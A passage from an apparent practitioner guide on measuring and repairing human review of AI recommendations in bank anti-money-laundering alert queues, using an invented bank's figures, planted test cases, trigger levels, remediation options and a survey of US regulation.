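Multiplying the first two rows shows that reviewers spent 360 minutes a day on alerts in the first quarter, then 352, 357 and 351 in the next three. They worked about six hours a day throughout and handled the extra alerts by spending less time on each. If they had kept to 30 minutes per alert in the fourth quarter, the backlog would have grown by 660 alerts every working day, and the manager would have noticed within a week.

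Managers have good reason to watch the backlog because regulators watch it too. According to Orrick's *NYDFS Fines Trading Platform for BSA/AML, Transaction Monitoring and Cybersecurity Lapses* (2022), New York's Department of Financial Services considers the absence of significant backlogs one mark of adequate monitoring. The department also expects enough skilled staff and a proper way to escalate alerts, but those are harder to chart.

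The same regulator, NYDFS (2023), later found that growth had overwhelmed the compliance system of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase by the end of 2021, leaving a substantial backlog of unreviewed alerts. Mondaq's *US Crypto Exchange Consents to $100M DFS Settlement for AML Compliance Failures* reports that the backlog exceeded 100,000 and that Coinbase hired more than a thousand outside contractors to "burn through" it. An audit firm then examined one backlog of about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared. More than half failed the quality check, and one contractor failed on 96% of the alerts sampled. A chart of the backlog would have suggested progress while the contractors were closing those alerts, despite the poor quality of their reviews.

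Software can produce the same illusion, as it did with the alerts that the OCC found wrongly auto-closed at Community Federal Savings Bank.

### The pair that settles the matter

Falling review times and rising agreement at Alderwick do not prove that review has got worse, because better tools can also save time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that people used to check an AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster, with no meaningful effect on their accuracy. They also became more confident, so asking reviewers how sure they feel wouldn't show whether review has got worse either.

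A rising load can be innocent too. With the money-mule model in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, alerts and yield rose together.

At Alderwick, the manager should read agreement with the AI alongside the planted cases caught.

| | Reviewers catch as many planted cases | Reviewers catch fewer planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI rises | Probably a better model or better tools | Reviewers are checking less |
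| Agreement stays level | No sign of trouble | Reviewers are rushed or tired, or the cases are harder |

Alderwick's agreement rate rose by ten percentage points while the share of planted cases its reviewers caught fell from 90% to 62%. If agreement had risen because the model improved, that share should not have fallen.

The pair only works if the AI gets some of the planted cases wrong. If it correctly recommended reporting all 50, a reviewer who accepted every recommendation without reading the cases would score 100%. So Alderwick runs its planted cases through the AI first and includes 20 that the AI wrongly recommends closing. Scoring those 20 separately from the other 30 shows how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes, which can't be read from the total score alone.

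| Planted cases caught (Alderwick, invented) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended reporting (30 cases) | 29 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| AI recommended closing (20 cases) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 1 |

By the fourth quarter the reviewers are doing little more than passing on the AI's answer. The split also gives an earlier warning. If nothing had changed, a gap as large as the one between 45 and 38 out of 50 would arise by chance about one time in nine, so a cautious manager might wait another quarter. A gap as large as the one between 16 and 8 out of 20 would arise only about one time in 45. But Alderwick has to keep the size of each group constant, because if a new model recommends reporting some of the 20, the total will improve even if the reviewers haven't changed.

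The fall to 62% also exaggerates the harm to real work, because the AI gets 40% of these planted cases wrong but only 25% of real ones (100 out of 400 in the earlier example). If 400 real cases still reached reviewers each month, and we apply separate catch rates to the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong, reviewers would have missed 30 a month in the first quarter and 95 a month in the fourth.

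Yield would not have shown this clearly. If reviewers report only real cases, yield falls from 3.5% to 1.3% over the year. But because the number of alerts more than doubled, yield would have fallen to 1.6% even if reviewers had kept catching 370 real cases a month, so a manager would reasonably blame the screen for the drop.

### What an override rate can hide

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests comparing reviewers' override rate with the machine's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a machine that sometimes errs is not reviewing its output, even if the official procedure requires review.

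This check catches the worst case but would not flag Alderwick's fourth quarter, when the AI was wrong on 2% of alerts and reviewers overrode 2% of its recommendations. If reviewers rejected wrong recommendations as rarely as they did in the planted cases, one time in 20, they corrected only 10 of the 200 errors in every 10,000 alerts. The other 190 of their 200 overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

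Review was also flawed in the first quarter, when reviewers overrode 12% of recommendations, or 1,200 in every 10,000. If the AI's error rate was already 2%, at least 1,000 of those overrides were mistakes. In that case, some of the later fall in overrides was an improvement, probably with fewer innocent customers escalated, although the number of cases caught also fell sharply. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes the general point that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading the figures together with reviews of actual cases.

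The number of decisions reviewers change after seeing an AI's view can be a poor measure of how well they spot its errors. In the *EduPanel* (2026) experiment, experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they could partly tell them apart. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). A bank could have the same problem if it asks reviewers to decide before they see the AI's view and then counts how many change their minds.

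The override rate combines two mistakes that are worth measuring separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. To measure them, Alderwick would have to find out whether the advice was right, for example by having senior investigators recheck 100 agreements and 100 overrides each quarter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise recommends auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. Most banks would probably think first of auditing overrides, because those look like the exceptions.

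If the software stores the reviewer's first decision, the bank can use a narrower measure that Aubreville takes from medical research. It counts the cases in which a person was right at first but changed their mind after wrong advice from the AI. This isolates the harm done by the advice, but it leaves out reviewers who never formed a view of their own.

Agreement can't replace a known answer, even when it is nearly unanimous. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) analyzes the mathematics of combining people's votes on an item. If nothing is known about whether the voters tend to be right or wrong, the majority has a 50% chance of being correct, however lopsided the vote. Checking an answer by agreement therefore requires some outside evidence of the voters' accuracy.

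### How researchers measure alert fatigue

Alderwick's reviewers may have alert fatigue, but researchers have no agreed way to tell. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, a 2026 review by Ray, Wilson and colleagues, looked for definitions in earlier systematic reviews of the warnings that medical software shows to doctors. Of the 22 reviews that qualified, only one explained how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts.

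The most common measures across the 22 reviews were the number of alerts (12 reviews), the override rate (10) and the acceptance rate (10). Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate, so most could not distinguish fatigue from sensible dismissal of useless warnings.

The lack of a definition of alert fatigue can lead to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors overrode some kinds of warning much more than others. Drug-interaction warnings had the most inappropriate overrides, though not the most overrides overall. Ray and colleagues think that alert fatigue would produce similar override rates for every kind of warning, and that these doctors may instead have underestimated one kind. If so, showing severity more clearly might help more than issuing fewer warnings.

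Others would expect fatigue to be worst for the noisiest type of alert. If Alderwick's reviewers rushed through alerts from a single rule, managers could disagree about whether it was fatigue. Both views seem plausible, and nothing in the review shows which is right.

Ray and colleagues propose their own measure, which is a statistically significant and sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after allowing for other influences. They describe it as hypothetical and in need of testing. At a bank, an appropriate response is a correct decision, so the bank would need planted cases or second reviews to measure the rate. Alderwick's results show a sustained fall but don't establish that fatigue caused it, because the load and the reviewers' reliance on the AI changed over the same months.

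For computer security, Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue using limits that each site sets on undecided alerts, false alarms and accuracy lost over a shift. The limit on undecided alerts would have detected no fatigue at Alderwick, where reviewers decided almost every alert.

### Which indicators rest on evidence

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these indicators predicts missed cases at a bank.

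Planted cases and samples are the best-grounded indicators because they count misses instead of predicting them. But *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites research showing that planted errors can make detection look better than it is, presumably because invented mistakes are often easier to spot than natural ones.

The evidence for using alerts per reviewer and minutes per alert as warning indicators comes from other fields, mainly smear screening and patent review. Those studies support watching whether the two figures rise or fall, but a bank can't use them to work out how many minutes per alert are enough.

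Some evidence also supports checking whether reviewers opened the documents. *Counting the Bandages* tested reviews of briefs written by an AI that made errors in 30% of them. When reviewers were told the true rate, they looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When they were told the rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. The difference came entirely from how much they checked. People in a bank might not react so strongly, but the result suggests that Alderwick should also ask its reviewers how often they think the AI is wrong.

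*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) comes closest to directly testing behavioural signs. It recorded how people moved between a language model and three tasks, and selected 54 behaviour patterns that predicted over-reliance. In one, people repeatedly scrolled once through the model's answer and then clicked on the task. In another, people who relied heavily on the model hesitated before asking it anything, so taking longer over a decision doesn't prove that someone is being careful. Patterns selected because they fit one dataset usually predict less well on the next, and none of the tasks was bank work.

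The evidence is mixed on whether escalations by hour of shift are a reliable warning indicator. Detection fell over the day among radiologists reading bowel scans, but it did not fall over a session in England's breast screening. If escalations drop in the afternoon, that is a reason to plant some test cases then, to check whether reviewers are missing more.

The evidence for using backlogs, turnover and late reports as warning indicators comes mostly from enforcement cases. Miller & Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* recounts a 2018 order against UBS Financial Services, which had failed to hire and keep enough AML staff. Case backlogs followed, and the firm could not investigate and report on time. The link makes sense, but enforcement cases cover firms that failed, and regulators don't publish turnover figures for firms that lost as many people and coped.

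The remaining indicators are based on practice: the spread of decision times, near-identical reasons, reopened cases and, as a predictor of misses, the override rate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends tracking several of the measures in the table, including queue age, approvals per hour, time spent on each item, escalation and override rates, and the share of planted errors caught. This is sensible advice for people who oversee AI agents, but it is not evidence of which measures work.

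### Setting trigger levels

A trigger level is the value at which somebody has to act. None of these sources gives a number that would suit every firm. A figure borrowed from another bank would mostly reflect that bank's customers and software, so Alderwick has to set its trigger levels from its own records.

1. Choose a baseline period of about three months in which planted cases and second reviews showed good results. Leave out the first weeks after a new AI system arrives, because people's reliance on it may not have settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back.
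2. For each indicator, calculate the weekly average and the standard deviation, which shows how much it normally varies.
3. Set the trigger two standard deviations from the average on the worrying side, and require two weeks in a row.
4. Write down who acts and what they do first.

If reviewers averaged 30 minutes per alert in the baseline period, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, the trigger is 26 minutes. In the dashboard above, reviewers crossed it during the second quarter.

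The two-week rule protects the managers themselves from alert fatigue. If an indicator follows a bell curve, it will fall more than two standard deviations on the worrying side in about 2.3% of ordinary weeks. With 14 indicators, that means a false alarm roughly every three weeks. If each week were independent of the last, requiring two in a row would cut this to less than one every two years. In practice, a holiday or a new product can affect several weeks in a row, so false alarms will come more often than that.

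Planted cases need a different calculation. If reviewers normally catch 90% of them, they will catch 40 or fewer out of 50 in a quarter about 2.5% of the time by chance, so 40 is a reasonable trigger. But it is not very sensitive, since it would go off in only about 56% of quarters if the true catch rate fell to 80%. The 90% baseline should come from a year or more of results, because catching 45 out of 50 in a single quarter is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 78% to 97%.

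In the dashboard, the indicator for minutes reached its trigger one quarter before the indicator for planted cases, which fell to 38 in the third quarter. The early signal would have justified planting extra cases at once instead of waiting for the normal schedule, but not blaming or hiring anyone.

The baseline also has to stay fixed. If Alderwick had set its trigger at a 30% fall from the previous quarter, the trigger would never have gone off, because minutes per alert fell by 27%, then 23%, then 24%. Yet reviewers ended the year with less than half their original time per alert. A bank that started measuring in the fourth quarter would do worse still, because it would record 13 minutes per alert and 98% agreement as normal.

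To control workload, Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the number of reviews per person, with a separate limit for each level of risk. Alderwick's results would support a provisional limit of about 16 alerts a day, since the catch rate had hardly changed at that level but was clearly lower at 21. The bank should test that limit before adopting it, because the data cover only four quarters and reliance on the AI grew over the same period. Reid and colleagues also propose giving the same cases to people with plenty of time and comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. If Alderwick's reviewers caught most of the missed cases when given 30 minutes, the cases were not too hard for them.

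### What happens when pay depends on the numbers

Once pay depends on an indicator, staff have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. At Alderwick, a bonus for closing 25 alerts a day would reward the behaviour shown in the dashboard.

Targets meant to encourage careful review can fail too. If the bank required at least 20 minutes per alert, a reviewer could leave a finished file open and read something else. The average review time would look acceptable, but an unusual number of decisions would have recorded times of 20 or 21 minutes.

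A target for overrides would be worse. Suppose Alderwick decided that an attentive reviewer should reject 5% of the AI's recommendations. The easiest way to comply would be to reject 500 of every 10,000 more or less at random. Since the AI is wrong 2% of the time, those rejections would correct about 10 errors and create 490 new ones.

Outcome measures are open to the same pressure, often from managers. A team leader can raise yield by sending fewer doubtful alerts to investigators, and can reduce the number of reopened cases by discouraging people from reopening them. FinCEN's usual 30-day reporting deadline runs from the date the bank first detected the suspicious facts, so staff might be tempted to record a later date to keep a report from counting as late. Low counts therefore need checking as well as high ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* makes a similar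 point about appeals against automated decisions, which may be few because people don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. Branch staff will likewise make few referrals if they have learned that nobody wants them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that when staff work under a throughput target, overriding the machine should not harm their careers. That is hard to guarantee, because an override usually takes longer than an acceptance, so the reviewer closes fewer alerts that day. It would be simpler for Alderwick to drop individual throughput targets and use the behaviour indicators only to decide where to look.

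If the bank wants to reward good review, it could use a blind second reading of a random sample of each team's files, including both closures and reports, which is harder to manipulate than any count. Basing bonuses on planted test cases would give reviewers a reason to warn colleagues about them.

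## Correcting a review process that is failing

At the end of the fourth quarter, Alderwick's 44 reviewers spend 13 minutes on each alert and catch only one in 20 of the planted cases that the AI wrongly recommends closing. If real cases resemble the planted ones, the reviewers miss about 95 real cases a month. Most lasting repairs take months, so the bank needs to start with steps that limit the damage in the meantime.

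1. Protect the highest-risk cases, on the same day if possible.
2. Stop whatever is causing the misses.
3. Estimate how many cases reviewers missed, when, and in which kinds of alert.
4. Re-review the past closures most likely to be wrong.
5. Redesign the process so that capacity matches volume.

Buying a better system is the last step, though a manager under pressure may want to start there. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, guidance from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, generally advises against introducing new monitoring tools during major repairs. A new tool would give tired reviewers something else to learn, and the bank would struggle to tell whether the repairs or the tool had changed the results.

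### Protecting urgent cases and stopping the cause

Alderwick can't spend 30 minutes on every alert, so it has to choose which ones get that much time. The AI's score alone is a poor guide, because reviewers already rely on the AI too much. The bank could instead choose alerts with a possible sanctions match, money it can still stop, a customer it has reported before, or a referral from branch staff.

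If these make up a tenth of the 23,760 monthly alerts, reviewing them will take ten reviewers about 1,190 hours a month. Alderwick should assign them to its most experienced reviewers and hide the AI's recommendation from those reviewers. The other 34 will then have just over 11 minutes per alert instead of 13 and will probably miss more. The bank might accept that for a few weeks but not for a year.

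The misses could come from too little time, too much trust in the AI, or both. To find out, Alderwick could give two groups of reviewers the same 20 planted cases that the AI gets wrong. One group would see the AI's recommendation and have 30 minutes per case, while the other would have 13 minutes and no recommendation. If the first group catches three and the second catches 12, the recommendation is causing most of the misses, and the bank can hide it from reviewers the same day.

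Other causes have quick remedies. The bank can suspend daily closing targets, switch off a faulty auto-closing rule or pause the product that produces the alerts. Switching off auto-closing will create a backlog, which looks bad, but reviewers can still reach the alerts in it. The OCC order against Community Federal requires the bank to clear backlogs promptly and report them to its board and management. Alderwick's board should also know how many alerts are waiting, how old they are and when the bank expects to clear them.

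### Estimating and re-reviewing past closures

If reviewers received 400 real cases every month, the planted-case results imply that they missed 30 a month in the first quarter and 40, 60 and 95 a month in the next three, or about 675 over the year. Reopening all of the nearly 200,000 files closed that year would take the whole team more than 18 months, so Alderwick should reopen a sample first.

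About 465 of the missed cases are from the last two quarters. Suppose the bank draws a blind sample of 400 closures from each main type of alert in that period. In one type, where money from a new payer went abroad within a day of arriving, 16 of the 400 turn out to be reportable. That type has 6,000 closures, so the best estimate is 240 missed cases, with a range of about 140 to 380.

| Closures in the last two quarters (Alderwick, invented) | Files | Estimated misses | Hours to re-review |
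|---|---|---|---|
| New payer, money sent abroad within a day | 6,000 | 240 | 3,000 |
| All other types | 119,000 | 225 | 59,500 |

The first group contains about half of the misses and needs a twentieth of the work, so Alderwick should reopen every file in it. Only one file in 530 in the second group is reportable, so the bank would do better to search that group for particular facts, such as a payer that later appeared in a SAR.

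Someone other than the original reviewer should reread each file, taking the full half hour and without seeing the AI's recommendation. This reviewer should also see what the customer did afterwards, since the aim is now to find crime rather than to grade a colleague. The newest files should come first, because the bank has a better chance of stopping the money in those cases. Before the rereading starts, Alderwick also needs to have people available to write the reports. At three hours each, 240 reports would take 720 hours, and each is due soon after a reviewer recognises the case.

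The look-backs that regulators order are larger versions of this exercise. The OCC based Bank of America's look-back on tests of whether the bank's repairs to its monitoring worked. Testing first makes sense because the faults in the system show which transactions to reopen. The OCC can also widen the look-back after seeing the results.

A bank can start a look-back before a regulator orders one. Law360's *How Transaction Lookbacks Can Guide Fintech Companies* argues that a voluntary look-back may let the firm choose its scope, method and staff, and fit the work to its resources. Cullen and Dykman's *OCC Consent Order Signals Increased Regulatory Access to Independent Consultant Work Product* (2026) notes that Community Federal's regulator can see its consultants' preliminary findings and working papers, and warns of a chilling effect on what such reviews put in writing. But a bank that writes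 less will find it harder to explain why it let a closure stand. The OCC required Bank of America to document the key facts behind each decision not to file.

### Six ways to close the gap

Spending 30 minutes on each fourth-quarter alert would take 99 reviewers, and Alderwick has 44. It can add capacity, reduce the number of alerts, or do both.

| Remedy | What it costs | Whom it exposes | Evidence to show first |
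|---|---|---|---|
| More staff | Salaries and months of training | Victims of crimes that new reviewers miss while learning | Reviewers catch more planted cases when they have more time |
| Retuned rules | Developers' and investigators' time | Victims of crimes that only the old rules caught | A reading of past reports that the new rules would have missed |
| Grouping related alerts | Work to link the bank's records | Victims, if one wrong closure covers many alerts; innocent people linked by a shared address | A blind trial of the same alerts, grouped and separate |
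| Raising the threshold | Very little money | Victims of crimes that score just below the new threshold | A sample from the band that would drop out |
| Auto-closing a defined class | Sampling for as long as it continues | Victims of reportable cases in that class | A random sample of the class, investigated in full |
| Slowing the business | Lost income | Customers whom the bank turns away | Proof that the business creates the alerts, and a test that the restriction works |

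Hiring is the safest remedy for existing cases but the slowest. It can also fail if the bank brings in unskilled people, as Coinbase did with some of its contractors.

Retuning can improve the queue without shrinking it. The money-mule model in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* raised the share of alerts that were productive from 61% to over 89%. That implies that unproductive alerts fell from about 82 to 33 a month, while productive ones, which take the longest to investigate, roughly doubled from 129 to 269. The bank found more crime, so it probably needed more investigators.

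The Wolfsberg Group accepts that a new system may miss some cases the old one caught, provided that it produces better leads for the police. It recommends checking the quality of the reports the new system would miss, and considers it outdated to run both systems side by side, though its members would save money from lighter testing. Alderwick would have stronger reasons than most banks to run both for a while, because its reviewers have been closing real cases and their past decisions are unreliable to test against.

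Grouping alerts saves time when reviewers would otherwise open the same customer's file repeatedly. If Alderwick turned 10,400 alerts into 7,000 cases that took 36 minutes each, the work would fall from 5,200 hours to 4,200. Reviewers can still see every alert, so grouping is a good early choice, as long as new activity can reopen a closed group.

Raising the threshold is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to abuse. U.S. Bank's alert caps also reduced the number of alerts to review, and FinCEN found that the bank still had too few staff to review them.

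Slowing the business is the only remedy on the list that directly reduces future growth. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, explains why this matters. If the work grows by a share *g* each year and capacity stays level, multiplying capacity by *k* buys

ln(*k*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If alerts grow by 30% a year, doubling the staff keeps the workload per reviewer below its current level for 2.6 years. Removing 40% of the alerts has the same effect as multiplying capacity by 1.67, and keeps the workload below that level for 1.9 years. Alderwick's alerts grew by 125% in a year, and at that rate doubling the staff would last about ten months. Growth rarely stays constant, but a bank that expects to keep expanding should not treat one round of hiring as a permanent solution.

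A restriction on new business also needs testing. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) on Monzo, a British app-based bank, describes a requirement from August 2020 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo did not apply all of it properly or test its compliance adequately. By June 2022 it had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the requirement, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million for this and for earlier weaknesses in its controls. The restriction was narrow enough for Monzo to keep growing, and it had 5.8 million customers by February 2022.

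Waiting to act probably cost TD Bank far more than pausing one product early would have. Its penalties included a $434 billion limit on its US assets, and American Banker's *TD reports progress on turnaround as AML efforts press on* reports that its US loans fell by about 11% in a year as it shrank its balance sheet. According to American Banker's *TD has completed 'majority' of US AML remediation*, the bank also spent $507 million on AML repairs in one fiscal year and expected to spend a similar amount in the next.

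### Auto-closing the lowest-scoring 40%

Suppose Alderwick receives its original 10,400 alerts a month but has only 26 reviewers. They have 18 minutes per alert and catch 75% of the 400 real cases. The bank considers auto-closing the lowest-scoring 40%, or 4,160 alerts, of which 0.5% are reportable.

| Alderwick, one month (invented) | Review everything | Auto-close the lowest 40% |
|---|---|---|
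| Alerts for reviewers | 10,400 | 6,240 |
| Minutes per alert | 18 | 30 |
| Real cases auto-closed | 0 | 21 |
| Real cases that reach reviewers | 400 | 379 |
| Sensitivity needed to report 300 cases | 75% | 79% |

Reviewing the 4,160 alerts properly, at half an hour each, would take 2,080 hours, the work of 17 people. Reviewers currently spend 18 minutes on each, so auto-closing them frees 1,248 hours, enough to restore the half hour for everything else.

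To make up for the 21 lost cases, reviewers' sensitivity has to rise from 75% to 79%, a relative increase of about 5.5% (400/379). In Alderwick's dashboard, reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted cases (90%) in the first quarter, when they had 30 minutes per alert, and 38 of 50 (76%) in the third, when they had 17. If the extra time restored their sensitivity to 90%, they would report 341 cases instead of 300. But their trust in the AI also grew as their time fell, so more time alone may not restore all of the lost sensitivity.

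A team that already catches 90% would have to reach 95% to make up the loss, and a team already above 95% could never do so. Auto-closing therefore makes more sense for an overloaded team than for one that is coping.

The 0.5% rate matters just as much. If reviewers improve to 90%, auto-closing at least breaks even as long as no more than 1.6% of the class is reportable. If they improve only to 80%, the limit is 0.6%. If Alderwick sets its limit at 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, a random sample of 2,000 files has about an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the limit. Investigating those files takes 1,000 hours, most of what the first month of auto-closing would save.

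The bank then has to keep sampling, and *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* works out how much. Its method leaves each group of cases with reviewers until random audits support automating that group, and it counts the audits as part of the workload. In a simulation on online payments, people had to review 27.0% of all events when 5% were audited. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23.2%, because better evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

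Evidence also becomes less reliable with age, so the method subtracts an allowance for possible change from the bank's limit. If Alderwick thinks the rate could have risen by 0.2 percentage points since the audit, it needs evidence of a rate below 0.8% instead of 1%. Even with no errors, the sample would then need 373 files instead of 299. In the online-payment data, a yearly review would have been far too slow. When the simulation allowed the error rate to rise each day by 2.5% of the limit, the share of events that software could handle fell from 84.4% to 5.4%.

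A small number of missed frauds can also involve large sums. In one set of card payments from the same study, fraud's share of automatically approved payments was about three times as large by value as by number. Alderwick should therefore exclude large payments from auto-closing, along with sanctions matches, staff referrals and new products.

### Whether a person should review every alert

*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, where someone signs off, from substantive review, where someone questions the evidence. Alderwick's fourth-quarter review is mostly ceremonial. Few would defend it, but people disagree about what should replace it.

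One option is to stop routinely reviewing low-risk alerts and audit the software instead. Reviewers who catch one in 20 of the AI's wrong closures add little protection, yet the bank counts them as a safeguard. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that when AI automates the analysis itself, the time saved depends on people checking less. Alderwick's reviewers work 5,280 hours a month. Using 1,000 of those hours for random audits would at least show the bank how often the software is wrong.

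Audits measure past errors, but launderers look for whatever gets through now. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* proves that no set of audits can guarantee the current error rate without some assumption about how fast it changes. In its worst simulated case, a firm that assumed no change approved unsafe automation almost every time, compared with 4% of the time when it assumed the right amount of change. Auditors may also lose their skill if they rarely handle ordinary cases.

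Naito would limit what enters the queue. If the items need more time in total than reviewers have, review becomes a formality. More accurate AI does not necessarily solve this. Naito calculates that if AI triples the applications to a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. With a firm limit on reviewers' hours, the overload at least shows up as a queue, whereas hurried review hides it.

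Naito's main examples are patent offices, courts and journals, where work can often wait. A bank has a filing deadline, and the money may be gone by next week. But Naito notes that an institution that controls its own caseload may be able to keep up by adding reviewers. Banks have some of that control, because they choose their customers and products. The limit therefore makes more sense for a bank when applied to new business than to alerts.

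Others would keep a person on every decision. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that this is the current default, although many expected looser supervision later. The best argument for keeping a person involved is that someone must answer for the result. A report can set off a police investigation, and wrongly closing a case can leave a victim without help. A person can explain the decision, face questions about it and notice things no rule anticipated. The law also restricts some fully automated decisions.

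But a signature doesn't give a reviewer control. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little influence over. A reviewer with 13 minutes and a daily target is close to being one. A named manager who approves the auto-closing rule, reads the audit results and can switch the rule off has more power over the outcome and can answer for it more honestly.

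The three positions fit different decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the kind of oversight to the stakes, with people approving individual decisions when the value is high or the person affected is vulnerable. At Alderwick, people should decide whether to report a customer or freeze an account, and they need enough time to decide. Software can close a low-risk class of alerts as long as audits of that class stay within the limit. If an audit fails, those 4,160 alerts return to the queue the next morning, so before turning on auto-closing, the bank has to know where it would find the other 17 reviewers.

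## What regulators require of human review

Alderwick can auto-close 4,160 alerts a month only if the law allows software to make that decision. The main financial crime rules in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Hong Kong do not expressly require a person to read every alert. They cover what a firm reports, how it treats customers and who is accountable for failures, so a bank has to work out for itself how much human review it needs.

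Banks must follow laws and regulations. Supervisory guidance describes good practice, a speech shows only how an official is thinking, and a proposed rule is not binding until the agency makes it final. Several of the American texts below are still proposals.

### "Reason to suspect" in US law

The US regulation *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR, as of August 2026) requires a bank to report a transaction of $5,000 or more when the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, or that the transaction is designed to evade the rules or has no apparent lawful purpose.

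The duty falls on the bank, and the regulation does not specify who must form the suspicion. "Reason to suspect" also covers more than what a reviewer actually thought. If the furniture importer's odd invoice was already in the customer's file when a hurried reviewer closed the alert without opening the file, nobody at Alderwick suspected anything, but the bank arguably had reason to. The SEC reasoned similarly about Merrill Lynch's samples.

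A bank must also report a transaction that is unusual for the customer, unless it knows of a reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". That phrase is the closest the regulation comes to requiring an investigation. A reviewer who pasted in the AI's summary would struggle to show that anyone had examined the facts, but the regulation doesn't require a person to examine them.

A bank must keep the documents behind each report for five years. This regulation does not require the same for alerts the bank closes without a report, even though those alerts include the suspicious activity that reviewers missed.

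In a joint statement in September 2026, regulators said that staff may ask a customer about the purpose of a transaction or the source of the money, but may not reveal that a SAR exists. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) summarises the statement. An Alderwick reviewer can therefore ring the importer about the invoice, although confidentiality is sometimes given as a reason not to question a customer.

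### Staff, training and testing

A separate regulation, eCFR's *Subpart B—Programs*, requires a US bank's AML programme to include internal controls, independent testing, someone in charge of daily compliance, training for appropriate staff, and procedures for understanding customers and monitoring their transactions. It does not specify how many reviewers the bank needs, a minimum time per case or what share of reportable cases the bank must catch.

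The regulation requires independent testing but doesn't specify what it must include, and the bank's own personnel may do it. A tester could confirm that every closed alert has a note and a signature without reinvestigating any of them, and so could fail to find missed cases.

Regulators enforce staffing requirements mainly through penalties, such as FinCEN's against U.S. Bank and Canaccord. Those penalties came years after the decisions that led to the violations, so they do little to help a manager decide whether 13 minutes per alert is lawful.

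### FinCEN's proposed programme rule

In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed to rewrite the programme rule. A bank would have to *establish* a programme by designing one that suits its risks, and then *maintain* it by carrying it out "in all material respects". Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators would generally take significant action only over a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out.

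The other banking agencies proposed matching rules, and the Federal Reserve was the last to join, in July. All of these rules were still proposals when Morrison Foerster reviewed them in late October, so the older regulation still applies.

Alderwick's fourth quarter, when its reviewers were missing about 95 of 400 real cases a month, could count as a significant or systemic failure. One of FinCEN's examples is a bank that does not perform its procedures consistently because its resources have become inadequate, including where it consistently ignores warnings. Alderwick could argue that its reviewers performed the procedure because they signed off every alert. An examiner could answer that the procedure was to investigate the alerts, and that the reviewers had stopped doing so.

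The bank's liability would depend largely on what it knew or should have known. FinCEN expects banks to learn of problems from independent tests, examiners' comments, management reports and the staff who run the programme. It also mentions monitoring backlogs, but Alderwick's backlog stayed at 500 all year. The planted cases did reveal the problem, and a board that saw those results and did nothing would be at serious legal risk. A bank that never planted any cases could say it didn't know, but that defence would be limited because it might still be found that it should have known.

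Under the proposal, examiners would not second-guess a bank's reasonable decisions about where to put resources. This would make it easier for Alderwick to move reviewers from low-risk alerts to dangerous ones, but it might also make it harder for an examiner to object to an understaffed team. A bank that experiments responsibly with new technology would also face no added enforcement risk solely for using it. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that, when deciding whether to act against a bank, the agency's director would consider whether the bank uses tools such as AI that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. Neither provision would excuse a bank whose tool closes the wrong alerts.

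FinCEN would also tell auditors to test against objective criteria and not to substitute their own judgement for the bank's. This could encourage auditors to score reviewers on planted cases, which is about as objective as a test of review can be. But it could also discourage them from reopening closed alerts, because disagreeing with a reviewer's decision requires judgement. The final rule would be clearer if it said that auditors may reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts.

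### Model-risk guidance that leaves out language models

US banking agencies have long published guidance on checking the statistical models banks use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced the general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used for anti-money laundering (AML).

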